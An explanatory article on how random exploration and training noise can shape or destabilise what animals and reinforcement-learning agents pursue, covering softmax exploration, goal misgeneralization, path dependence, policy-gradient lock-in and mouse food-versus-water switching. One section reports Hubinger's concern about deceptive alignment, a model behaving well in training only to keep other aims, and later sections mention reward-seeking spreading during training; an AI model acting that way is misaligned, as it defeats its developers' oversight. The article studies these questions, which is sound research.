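# Random exploration as a source of unstable goals in animals and trained AI

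## What noise, exploration and a change of goal mean

In the study of animals and learning machines, exploration means trying options other than the one that looks best. For example, a bee might visit an unfamiliar flower, or a program learning a game might play the move it rates second. Some exploration is a search for information and some is random. Both kinds help, because an agent that always takes the option it rates highest never learns how good the others are. Random choices can also affect what the agent later pursues, sometimes permanently.

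Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained software agents to reach a yellow line in small mazes. The training runs differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws. When two agents that had both learned to solve these mazes were put in a new maze with a green line and a yellow gem, one could head for the line and the other for the gem. Both reached their targets competently, and their success in the training mazes did not reveal the difference.

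### Ways of exploring

The maze agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. Its policy is the rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and training shifts the policy towards more total reward. Most methods give later rewards less weight, which favours policies that reach rewards sooner. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each step of delay reduces a reward's value by one per cent, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

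None of this works for actions the agent never tries. The crudest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice: with a small probability, written ε, the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated value. Kaelbling and colleagues objected, in their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, that such an agent is no more likely to try a promising alternative than a hopeless one. The softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann exploration, deals with this by tying the probability of an action to its estimated value Q(a):

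$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/T}}$$

T is the temperature, and raising it makes choices more random. Suppose an agent has three actions, with estimated values of 2, 1 and 0.

| Rule | Action worth 2 | Action worth 1 | Action worth 0 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.2 | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.49 |
| Softmax, T = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.44 |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0.83 |
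| Softmax, T = 5 | 40.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% | 1.09 |

The policies in the top two rows take the best action equally often. They differ in the other 13% of choices, where softmax mostly takes the second-best action.

Entropy, in the last column, measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. The formula is H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a), which gives 0 when one action has all the probability and 1.10 when three actions share it equally. Many training methods add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping H high. *Count Counts* (2025) shows that if the agent maximises estimated value plus β times entropy, the best policy is exactly the softmax rule, with β in place of T. Training with the bonus therefore teaches the policy the same spread that a softmax rule adds when the agent chooses an action.

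Designers can also add the noise to the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. *LLM-Explorer* (2025) describes these noisy networks alongside methods whose random nudges are correlated in time, so that a push in one direction tends to last. Such a push can send an agent somewhere unusual for many steps in a row, and an observer could easily mistake this for pursuit of a goal.

Other methods add a bonus to the reward when the agent reaches a rarely visited situation. *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information* (2026) lists the usual ways of judging rarity: counting visits or, where counting is impractical, measuring prediction errors or the entropy of the situations visited. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) say in *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* that random noise generally does well when the reward gives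 steady guidance, and bonuses do well when rewards are sparse. They add that a bonus can dilute the original reward and change which policy is best. That would change what the agent has reason to pursue, but the change would come mostly from the designer's bonus rather than from chance.

Epsilon-greedy and softmax choice both ignore how sure the agent is of its estimates, and *MaxInfoRL* (2024) calls them undirected for that reason. If two options have the same estimated value, both methods treat them the same, even if the agent has tried one a thousand times and the other once. Information-seeking exploration, which psychologists call directed exploration, favours the one tried once.

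People do both. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, had volunteers choose between two slot machines. The first four plays followed instructions, and then the volunteer had either one free choice or six. Wang and Wilson modelled the preference for the right-hand machine as

$$\Delta Q = \Delta R + A\,\Delta I + b + n$$

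Here ΔR is the difference in average payout so far, ΔI marks which machine the volunteer knows less about, b is a habit of favouring one side, and n is decision noise. The size of A measures directed exploration and the spread of n measures random exploration. Both were larger when six choices remained, which left time to use new information. The two also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) used magnetic stimulation to inhibit an area at the very front of the brain. This reduced directed exploration but left random exploration intact.

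### When variation counts as noise

Noise is variation in an agent's activity, choices or learning that its inputs and task do not determine. Psychologists often define it more narrowly. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines noise as the variability that remains within one individual who repeatedly faces very similar choices. This variability may arise in the senses, the mental computation or the response, and the paper treats learning as separate from all three. The wider definition includes learning because training a network also involves chance, such as the order in which examples arrive.

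It is hard to show that a given variation in behaviour is noise, because behaviour can look random when its cause wasn't recorded. Sanborn and colleagues cite a review in which people choosing between two gambles of similar value reversed their choice about a quarter of the time when shown the same pair again. Those reversals seem random, but so can a decision with a definite cause. Wang and Wilson give the example of a diner who skips a favourite restaurant after seeing an ex walk in. A scientist who doesn't record the ex's arrival will log the decision as random.

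They tried to measure how much of this goes on. Unknown to the volunteers, each slot-machine game appeared twice, several minutes apart, with identical opening plays and payouts. The two choices would always match if the display fully determined them, and would differ at a rate of 2p(1 − p) if deviations were pure chance, where p is the probability of picking the worse machine. For example, a volunteer who picks the worse machine 20% of the time should give mismatched answers 32% of the time. The volunteers' actual mismatch rate fell between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson estimate that the display determined at least 14% of the variability in random exploration, which leaves up to 86% for chance. The share due to chance could be smaller, because the 86% also includes the effect of anything that changed between the two plays, such as fatigue or a wandering mind.

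The effects of chance are easier to isolate in software. A program's random numbers come from an arithmetic procedure, and anyone with the seed can reproduce them. They still count as noise because neither the inputs nor the task determines them. An experimenter can't rerun a rat's training history, but can in principle rerun a program's, changing one source of chance and keeping everything else the same apart from small irregularities in the hardware.

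### Why a stray action is not a new goal

A goal is the outcome an agent competently steers towards across varied situations. Observers infer it from behaviour, and it may differ from what the designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish the intended objective, the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, the reward the agent appears to optimise. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new setting stays competent but pursues an objective that matched the intended one only during training.

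To distinguish goal misgeneralization from malfunction, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path. Either an agent optimising some reward produced it, or a fixed program with no objective did. If the first explanation fits better while the intended reward stays low, the agent has misgeneralized. Several candidate goals can still fit the same behaviour. One of their agents learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and when they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the end. Both "go right" and "go to the tall wall" explain this, and the researchers needed further experiments to favour "go right".

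On this definition, a random action does not by itself change the goal. The epsilon-greedy agent in the table has about a 13% chance at each step of doing something other than what it rates best, and after a stray step it heads back towards the same object. The chance that it departs from its preferred action ten times in a row is about two in a billion if each departure is independent, so a competent ten-step walk to some other object needs a different explanation.

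At a fork, a random step can change which goal the agent reaches without changing its preference. The step may leave the agent much nearer the gem than the line, and it may then sensibly take the gem. Putting the agent back at the fork with exploration switched off would show that it still prefers the line.

A "change of goal" can mean three different things, and each requires different evidence. One is goal switching, in which an agent moves between goals it already has without needing to learn anything new, as when a hungry and thirsty animal leaves food for water. To show this in software, an experimenter would freeze the agent's weights, present the same situation repeatedly, and see the agent competently pursue different outcomes at different times. Experimenters cannot switch off an animal's learning in this way, so the evidence must be switches that are too fast and too easily reversed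 for learning to explain.

Goal acquisition is a lasting change in what an agent pursues that results from learning. To show it, researchers must run the same tests before and after a period of learning, with exploration turned off both times, and find a new preference that persists. To attribute the change to chance, they must also replay the same period with different random draws and get a different result.

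Run-to-run variation means differences between agents trained by the same procedure with different random numbers. The evidence for it comes from giving a batch of these agents the same test. The maze agents differed in this way, but that doesn't show that any of them changed its goal, since each could have had its preference ever since it could first find the line. Nor does it show that exploration caused the differences, because the seed also set the initial weights and the training mazes.

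### Do early accidents decide what training produces?

How much this matters for AI depends on whether training tends to arrive at the same goals by any route. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out both possibilities in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He worried about a model that behaves well in training only to get through it with other aims intact. Such a model acts just like a sincere one throughout training, so a developer can't tell them apart by their behaviour in training and has to rely on something about the training process instead.

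Hubinger argued that under high path dependence, different training runs can produce very different models, and what a model learns first shapes what it can learn next. Under low path dependence, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on. As evidence of high path dependence, he cited copies of BERT, a language model, that sometimes generalised quite differently after the same further training, and reinforcement learning, where the same set-up can succeed on one run and fail on the next. As evidence of low path dependence, he cited grokking, in which a network performs poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm. He also cited work finding that gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, reaches particular solutions about as often as they turn up when weights are drawn at random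 and only the draws that perform well are kept. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence and allowed for a continuum between the two.

Little of that evidence is about goals. Training on an arithmetic task can converge on a right answer, but training on mazes that contain a yellow line doesn't settle whether the target is a line or a colour. When a reinforcement-learning run fails, it is usually because the agent lacks competence, not because it is competently pursuing a different goal.

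Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger, in their 2022 post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. One of their questions about more capable systems is whether a model's "goal" varies across seeds, and they stay mostly agnostic about the answer. If path dependence is high, a developer can learn a good deal about the finished model from a check made halfway through training, but two laboratories following nearly the same recipe may get models that differ in ways that matter. If it is low, the laboratories should get similar models, but the halfway check may be worthless. A commenter on the post offers what seems the right correction, that path dependence is a property of a particular training process, so some processes will have a lot of it and others little.

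Later experiments support that reading, at least for networks' internals. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks, slightly altering one of each pair and holding all other randomness equal. Changing a single weight early in training reliably sent the two towards different solutions. The effect faded quickly as training went on, and pretrained networks were far more stable than fresh ones, although more pretraining made some language models less stable. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews work in which language models pretrained with different seeds developed in much the same way, apart from some outlier runs. Kwok and colleagues measured weights, loss and internal activity, so their result shows that tiny changes can redirect training, but not whether they redirect goals.

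Alex Turner's 2022 thesis that reward is not the optimization target gives a reason to think random exploration might affect an agent's goals. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the agent need not come to care about reward itself. An agent that happens to be tracking green when it first touches the yellow line will get better at tracking green. What it was tracking depends on what it had already tried, which is partly a matter of luck.

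However, some reinforcement-learning algorithms provably reach the best policy whatever their early luck, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, records Turner's answer that the premises are too narrow to apply to future, more powerful systems. The writer Gwern objected there that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. If Gwern is right about the systems that matter, runs could differ greatly along the way and still produce agents with the same goal. The theorems don't determine which goal an agent learns in the mazes, though, because an agent that tracks green and one that tracks red can both be optimal there.

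Even if Turner is right, early accidents could matter little if every run learns to pursue the same feature. Langosco and colleagues reported that the misplaced goals in their experiments were consistent across seeds, including in a maze where agents trained on a yellow line chose between a yellow gem and a red line. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified that maze and made the line green, some agents chose the gem and others chose the line.

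## Mathematical models of how chance changes what an agent pursues

A ball rolling around a landscape with two valleys is a good model of goal switching, which needs no learning. Models of goal acquisition, in which learning makes the change last, usually start with an urn whose contents change with every draw.

### Switching between two settled pursuits

Suppose that a single number x describes what an animal is doing. Near −1 it is going after food, and near +1 it is going after water. The number moves through a landscape U(x), always sliding downhill while random pushes jostle it. The Langevin equation, named after the physicist Paul Langevin, describes this motion:

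$$dx = -U'(x)\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\,dW$$

U′(x) is the slope of the landscape, and the last term is the noise. Over a short time dt, the random pushes average zero and have a variance of 2D dt, so D sets the strength of the noise. Neuroscientists have fitted a model like this to data from mice that were both hungry and thirsty.

The function U = x⁴/4 − x²/2 describes a simple landscape with two valleys, at x = −1 and x = +1, separated by a ridge at x = 0 that is 1/4 higher. Without noise, the state rolls to the bottom of one valley and stays there. With noise at D = 0.05, it typically fluctuates by about 0.16 around the bottom. The ridge is 1 unit away, so crossing it takes a rare run of pushes in the same direction.

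In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long that takes on average:

$$\tau \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{U''(x_{\min})\,|U''(x_{\max})|}}\; e^{\Delta U/D}$$

ΔU is the height of the ridge above the valley floor. The second derivative U″ measures how sharply the landscape curves. Here it is 2 at the valley floor and −1 at the ridge, so the factor in front is 2π/√2, or about 4.4.

| Noise strength D | Mean time to cross | Chance of a switch within 100 time units |
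|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 54 | 84% |
| 0.05 | about 660 | 14% |
| 0.025 | about 98,000 | 0.1% |

Because D is in the exponent, halving it from 0.05 to 0.025 makes the wait almost 150 times as long. An experimenter who watched the least noisy of these agents for 100 time units would almost certainly conclude that it had only one goal.

The waiting times are also memoryless. An agent that has pursued food for 600 time units is no more likely to switch soon than one that started a moment ago, once both have settled in the valley. Experimenters can test for this, because an animal that stops eating when it is full becomes more likely to switch the longer it eats.

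An agent keeps its preference under this kind of noise. Over a long period, the state spends time at each point in proportion to exp(−U/D), which is the softmax rule again, with −U as the value and D as the temperature. If one of two valleys with the same shape is deeper by 0.05, the agent spends 2.7 times as long there when D is 0.05, and 7.4 times as long when D is 0.025. It still switches between valleys, but its visits to the deeper one last longer on average.

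Kramers' formula is accurate only when the ridge is several times higher than D. When D is 0.05, the ridge is five times higher, and the formula is already slightly off, giving about 660 time units where the exact integral gives about 730. When D is 0.25, the state is 37% as likely to be at the ridge as at the bottom of a valley, and the idea of a stay in one valley no longer makes much sense. The formula also assumes that the state has no momentum and that each push is independent of the last. Rare large jumps or pushes that persist in one direction can change the waiting time a great deal.

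The model assumes that the landscape stays fixed, which is the assumption most likely to fail in an animal. As a mouse eats, its hunger fades and the food valley gets shallower. If the valley disappears, the mouse will leave for water even without noise. Chance also can't create a lasting preference in this model, because a switch leaves the landscape unchanged. For a preference to last, the actions the agent happens to take must reshape the landscape.

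### How a lucky draw becomes a preference

The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance that the first three draws are all red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which is 1/4. The chances of two reds, one red and no reds are also 1/4 each. For any number of draws n, every count of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. As the draws continue, each urn settles to a steady share of red, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

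The average share of red across many urns stays at one half throughout, so a researcher who looked only at the average would not see the individual urns diverge. Early draws have the most influence. If an urn starts with one ball of each colour and the first ball drawn is red, red ends up in the majority three times out of four. Draws have less effect when the urn starts with more balls. The final share has a standard deviation of 0.11 when there are ten of each colour at the start, against 0.29 with one of each.

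The urn settles because each new ball matters less than the one before. Many learning rules don't slow down like this. In a rule devised by the economist John Cross, an agent that takes an action and receives a payoff r, between 0 and 1, moves the probability of that action a fraction r of the way towards 1. If two actions both pay 0.1, a first choice raises one of them from 50% to 55%. The urn follows the same rule, except that the fraction shrinks with every draw. When the fraction stays constant, the probability keeps changing at random until it approaches 0 or 1, and the chance that it approaches 1 equals the action's starting probability. Population geneticists call this drift, the process by which one of two equally good gene variants eventually takes over a small population.

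Theorists often average this effect away. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution, for an infinite population whose members copy successful neighbours:

$$d\pi_a = \pi_a\,(q_a - v)$$

Under the replicator equation, an action's share πₐ grows when its payoff qₐ is above the population's average payoff v. A single learner using Cross's rule changes its action probabilities in the same way on average. *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (2019) credits Börgers and Sarin with connecting the two in 1997, for two players in a repeated game and in the limit of small payoffs. The replicator equation's infinite population and vanishing payoffs remove the effect of chance, so two equally good actions keep the same ratio forever. A single learner with payoffs of 0.1, however, will end up committed to one of them.

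Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly after sampling its actions, raise the same problem. The policy gives each action a score θ, and the softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities. After sampling action a and receiving reward r, the program makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

where α is the step size and b is the baseline, a reference value subtracted from the reward. With two actions, this raises the sampled action's score by α(r − b)(1 − p), where p is that action's current probability, and lowers the other score by the same amount.

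Suppose both actions give a reward of 1, the step size is 1, there is no baseline, and each action starts with a probability of 50%. After the first draw, the sampled action's score rises by half a point and the other's falls by half a point. The gap between their scores goes from 0 to 1, and the sampled action's probability rises to 73%. If the program samples the same action again, the gap grows by another 0.54 and the probability reaches 82%. If it samples the other action instead, the first action's probability falls to 39%. The expected change in the gap is zero at every step, so all of this movement comes from which action the program happened to sample.

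A baseline of 1 removes the effect, because r − b is then zero and the policy doesn't change. But a real learner has to estimate the baseline, and a running average that starts at 0 helps little during the first few updates, when the policy is easiest to move. Random rewards also bring the effect back. If each action gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, the correct baseline is still 1, but the first update moves the probability of the sampled action to 73% or 27%. Averaging over many samples before each update helps more. With no baseline and 100 samples per update, the first update typically moves the policy by only about 2.5 percentage points.

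Without a baseline, this learner never settles completely, however long it runs. The neglected action always comes up again eventually and pulls the scores back sharply. But an action with a probability of 1% takes at least 100 draws to appear on average, and one with a probability of 0.1% takes at least 1,000. Training usually stops long before that, and the finished policy keeps whichever preference happens to be strongest at the time.

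Feedback can also occur through the reward, as when a model grades its own answers during training. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model this way 60 times. All 60 runs started from the same model but ended up somewhat different.

### When an early lead grows by itself

Sampling noise is needed to break a tie, but once one option is ahead, the update rule can widen the lead with no noise at all. Suppose an agent has three strategies. A and B both pay 1, and C pays 0. A starts with a probability of 60%, and the other two with 20% each. Now let the agent follow the exact average gradient in tiny steps, so that no luck is involved. Each score changes at the rate

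$$\frac{d\theta_a}{dt} = \pi_a\,(r_a - \bar r)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. A and B are equally far above average, but A's score grows three times as fast because A has three times the probability. The table compares this with the replicator equation, which keeps the ratio of A to B fixed.

| Share of C | A, policy gradient | B, policy gradient | A, replicator | B, replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
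| 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 7.8% | 74.9% | 17.3% | 69.2% | 23.1% |
| 0.9% | 90.8% | 8.3% | 74.3% | 24.8% |

Under the policy gradient, B loses more than half its share although it earns the full reward every time. If training never stopped, B would disappear altogether. The calculation assumes that each strategy has a separate score. In a neural network, practising one strategy can strengthen or weaken another, so the outcome could differ.

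*Differential Smoothing*, a 2025 paper on training language models, formally proves a similar effect to explain the measured loss of variety in these models' answers. It identifies a selection bias, because training can strengthen a correct answer only after the model produces it, and a reinforcement bias, because training strengthens correct answers more if they were likelier to begin with. The research group Geodesic uses the same kind of rich-get-richer model in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* to argue that a language model's dispositions before reinforcement learning deserve more attention. This argument clearly holds in the three-strategy example, where A wins because it started ahead. If an accident earlier in training gave A that lead, the later training will make the model almost certain to choose A, even though the later training has no randomness of its own.

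### Learners that commit to the worse option

So far the options have been equally good, so an agent loses nothing by settling on one. Chance can also make a learner commit to an option that gives less reward. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) proves this for natural policy gradient, a variant of the method above that learns much faster when it has the exact gradient. The paper's example has two slot-machine arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0.

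Natural policy gradient divides each update by the probability of the sampled action. In ordinary policy gradient, the updates to an action shrink as its probability nears 1. In natural policy gradient they don't, so a run of the same action drives the other action's probability down exponentially. An update raises the sampled action's probability if its reward is above the baseline and lowers it if the reward is below. If the two actions give rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline is −1, both rewards are above the baseline, so the program makes even the worse action more likely each time it samples it. Rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline would have the same effect.

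With a step size of 0.5 and even odds at the start, drawing the worse arm once cuts the better arm's probability to 27%. Further draws of the worse arm cut it to 16%, then 9%, then 6%. The probability of drawing the worse arm approaches 1 so fast that the product of these probabilities over all draws stays above zero. This product is the chance that the agent draws the worse arm every time, forever, and it equals 24%.

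Chung and colleagues proved that this chance is above zero for any fixed negative baseline and any fixed step size. If θ₀ is the starting score difference in favour of the better arm, and is zero or negative, they also give a lower bound:

$$P(\text{worse arm for ever}) \ge (1-e^{\theta_0})\,(1-e^{\theta_0+\alpha b})^{-1/(\alpha b)}$$

An agent that starts with a 27% chance of picking the better arm, with the same step size and baseline as before, has at least a 38% chance of never picking it. In simulations with a baseline of −1, 100 learners ran for 200 steps at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of learners ended up preferring the worse arm.

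Baselines are usually explained as a way to reduce the variance of the updates, but they can also affect which option an agent settles on. Chung and colleagues tested this with three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that strongly favoured the worst. They shifted the minimum-variance baseline up or down by 1/2, which gives the same variance either way. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best arm, but some runs with the lower baseline settled on the second-best, as did some with the unshifted one. They call learning with the lower baseline committal, because the agent keeps repeating whatever it has just done.

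Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this idea into a number. Imagine feeding a learning algorithm the same action a at every step, and watch how fast the probability of doing anything else shrinks. The committal rate is the largest power of t at which it shrinks:

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Big\{\beta \ge 0 : \limsup_{t\to\infty}\, t^{\beta}\,[1-\pi_t(a)] < \infty\Big\}$$

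They proved that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action. If the probability of trying something else after t repetitions is 1/(t + 1), a rate of 1, the chance of repeating the same action 1,000 times in a row is about 0.1%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the probability is 1/(t + 1)², a rate of 2, the chance of an unbroken run never drops below one half. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of 1, and natural policy gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate.

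A low rate isn't enough, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of 0 and learns nothing. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm which commits to some worse action as readily as to the best one can either be guaranteed to find the best action, with an error that shrinks no faster than 1/t, or converge faster with some chance of never finding it. The theorem also requires that choosing the best action never moves the algorithm away from it.

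Mei and colleagues think this is why practical methods such as PPO, which build on natural policy gradient, are so sensitive to the random seed. They propose training several agents and keeping the best. If 22% of runs fail independently, the chance that all five of five runs fail is about 0.05%. This works when failed runs earn low reward, but it doesn't help when every agent earns full reward and the agents differ only in which goal they pursue, as the maze agents did.

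Their proofs assume positive rewards that the agent observes without noise. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) allows noisy but bounded rewards, and shows that the natural method reaches the best action with probability 1 if the baseline is the policy's own average reward. The error then shrinks at the rate 1/t. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, but the baseline makes the agent commit less aggressively. Trying an action that yields less than the average reward now lowers that action's probability, and the agent goes on sampling every action. The guarantee requires the true average reward and a step size that depends on the true rewards, neither of which a real learner knows exactly.

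These theorems concern finding the action with the highest reward, and their error bounds depend on the gap between the best action and the next best. When two actions tie for best, the gap is zero and the bounds give no guarantee. A baseline equal to the average reward stops the drift once every remaining action earns the same reward. Before then, bad actions hold the average down, so each good action becomes more likely whenever the agent happens to sample it, and the final split between the good actions depends partly on chance. A well-chosen baseline can therefore stop chance from giving an agent a goal that earns less in training, but it doesn't determine which of two equally rewarded goals the agent will get.

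### Bad luck that nobody corrects

One or two bad experiences can also put an agent off a good option. In 2001 the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on a cold one either. A learner that repeats what has worked will try an overrated option again and discover the mistake, but it will keep underrating an option it has stopped trying.

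In a simple model, an agent chooses repeatedly between a safe option, which always pays 0, and a risky one, which pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The risky option is better, with an average payoff of +0.2. The agent starts with the risky option and switches permanently to the safe one if its average payoff so far drops below zero. The probability that this ever happens is 0.4/0.6, so two thirds of such agents end up avoiding the better option. If the two risky payoffs were equally likely, both options would be equally good on average, and every agent would eventually abandon the risky one.

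Chance favours neither colour in the urn, but this effect works against risky or new options, because these are most likely to look worse than they are after a short trial. The effect depends on the agent learning nothing about an option while avoiding it, and it weakens if the agent can watch others try the option or infer its value from something similar. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, but makes the agent stick longer with options that really are bad.

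For AI training, this suggests that an agent could lose an effective strategy after a few unlucky early attempts. The loss could help or harm the designers, depending on whether they wanted the agent to use that strategy.

### Which traits spread during training

A trained language model has far more than two or three strategies, and researchers have begun to model how its general traits become more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from several laboratories, introduces a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can act on the pressures behind misaligned traits. Van der Weij and colleagues also tested it in real training runs.

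The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, shows how an accounting of this general kind can work. In the form given in *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026), it splits the change in the average level of a trait z into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) + \frac{1}{\bar w}\,\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

Here w is how strongly selection favours each member of the population, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term describes selection, in which a trait spreads if it correlates with success. The second describes transmission, the change in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

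As an example of the first term, suppose a model writes ten answers and four contain a joke. The grader ignores jokes and rewards the six correct answers, three with a joke and three without. If training makes the model imitate the rewarded answers equally, the share of answers with jokes rises from 40% to 50%. The first term gives the same increase, because the covariance (0.06) divided by the average of w (0.6) is 0.1. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track hitchhikers in language models, which are traits that undergo selection although the reward does not explicitly target them.

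Sometimes a hitchhiker has a real connection with success, as it would if the joking answers came from a more careful style of reasoning. But in a small sample, the connection can easily be an accident. If jokes had nothing to do with being correct, six correct answers out of ten would still include three or four of the joking ones 45% of the time. The next batch then starts from a model that jokes more. Luck in later batches is as likely to reduce the habit as to increase it, so the habit drifts like a neutral gene in a small population, and it drifts more slowly when batches are larger. The equation describes a change after it happens but doesn't predict the next one, because the covariance can differ from batch to batch.

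Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and does that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking that starts out rare can come to dominate if training is diverse enough, though it needs more diversity the rarer it is at first.

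If training spreads 1,000 updates evenly over 100 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them has 10 chances to be reinforced, while a strategy that helps in all of them has 1,000. A fluke in one environment is therefore less likely to become a fixed habit, and in that respect varied training should make runs more alike. But if several general strategies earn the same reward, an early accident that favours one of them can affect everything the model does.

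### Why more exploration is only a partial remedy

Exploration protects against most of these failures by keeping the agent trying options it would otherwise abandon. If an epsilon-greedy agent with two options picks at random 2% of the time, it tries the option it likes less on 1% of its choices and has a 37% chance of never trying it in 100 choices. If it picks at random 20% of the time, that chance falls to about 0.003%. Given enough time, the agent will learn that the risky option in the hot stove example is the better one.

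The same randomness makes behaviour less stable. At a fork with a different goal down each branch, the agent with the higher setting will take the branch it likes less on 10% of visits, compared with 1% for the other agent. In the two-valley model, doubling the noise from 0.025 to 0.05 cuts the average stay from about 98,000 time units to 660. A learning agent can also never settle on one action. Mei and colleagues show that this happens when the baseline is higher than the best reward available, because every action then loses probability when the agent tries it.

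An entropy bonus shows the trade-off between lock-in and randomness most clearly. If two goals earn the same reward, the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus pursues each half the time, so the agent avoids lock-in only by picking its goal at random. The bonus is also better at preventing a commitment than at undoing one. When the probability of pursuing one goal is 99%, the bonus's pull back towards even odds is about a quarter as strong as at 73%.

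A developer can escape part of the trade-off by exploring heavily during training and then turning the randomness down in the finished system. An animal can't separate learning from later behavior as fully. In the landscape model, the developer's approach corresponds to starting with a high D and lowering it slowly, which gives the state time to find the deeper valley if there is one. If the two valleys are equally deep, the state stays in whichever one it occupied when crossings became rare.

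## Brain recordings and stimulation during switches between pursuits

In the two-valley model, noise can move an animal from food to water even when neither its needs nor its surroundings have changed. Richman, Ticea and colleagues tested this idea in mice in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023). Their experiment draws on a puzzle from Aristotle, who asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty, and equally far from food and drink, would stay stuck between them. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass.

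### Long runs and sudden switches

Each mouse sat with its head fixed in front of two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food. On two thirds of trials, an odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse got a drop of about five microlitres from whichever spout it licked first. On the other trials, a different odour signalled that neither was available. The mice went on for hundreds of trials, until they wanted no more of either.

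In 22 sessions that Richman and colleagues ran with 15 head-fixed mice, the mice chose either food or water many times in a row and then abruptly changed to the other. This pattern didn't fit a strategy of satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, of always correcting the greater need, which would make the mice alternate regularly, or of choosing at random each time. When hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. Greater thirst made a mouse more likely to leave the food, but its previous choice predicted the next one better than its needs did. Mice moving freely between two levers also repeated their choices many times in a row, so head-fixing didn't cause the pattern.

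Run lengths matched what happens when an animal has the same small chance of switching at every choice, here about 6%. With that chance, the average run is 16 choices long, half of all runs last 11 choices or fewer, and about one in twelve lasts more than 40. Noise-driven switching should produce this memoryless pattern. The amount of salty food a mouse ate in one run also did not predict how much it drank in the next, which it should have if the salt was making mice switch to water.

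The weak point is how Richman and colleagues measured need. They defined a mouse's thirst at any moment as the number of water rewards it would go on to collect before stopping. That is a reasonable proxy over a whole session, but a brief surge of thirst that a few drops could quench would barely change the count, so a switch caused by such a surge would look random.

### Activity that predicts the next choice

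In seven of the mice, the team recorded simultaneously from four probes with a total of 1,536 recording sites, spanning the frontal cortex to the midbrain. They focused on the second before each odour, when a mouse couldn't know which odour was coming or when. During that second, about 20% of the neurons in each session carried significant information about what the mouse would choose next. These neurons were spread across many regions, and the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of the information than the cortex.

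The neurons' combined activity predicted the next choice with high accuracy, and did so equally well after trials without a reward. This suggests that the activity wasn't just left over from the last reward. Small movements of the face and body also predicted the choice, but less accurately.

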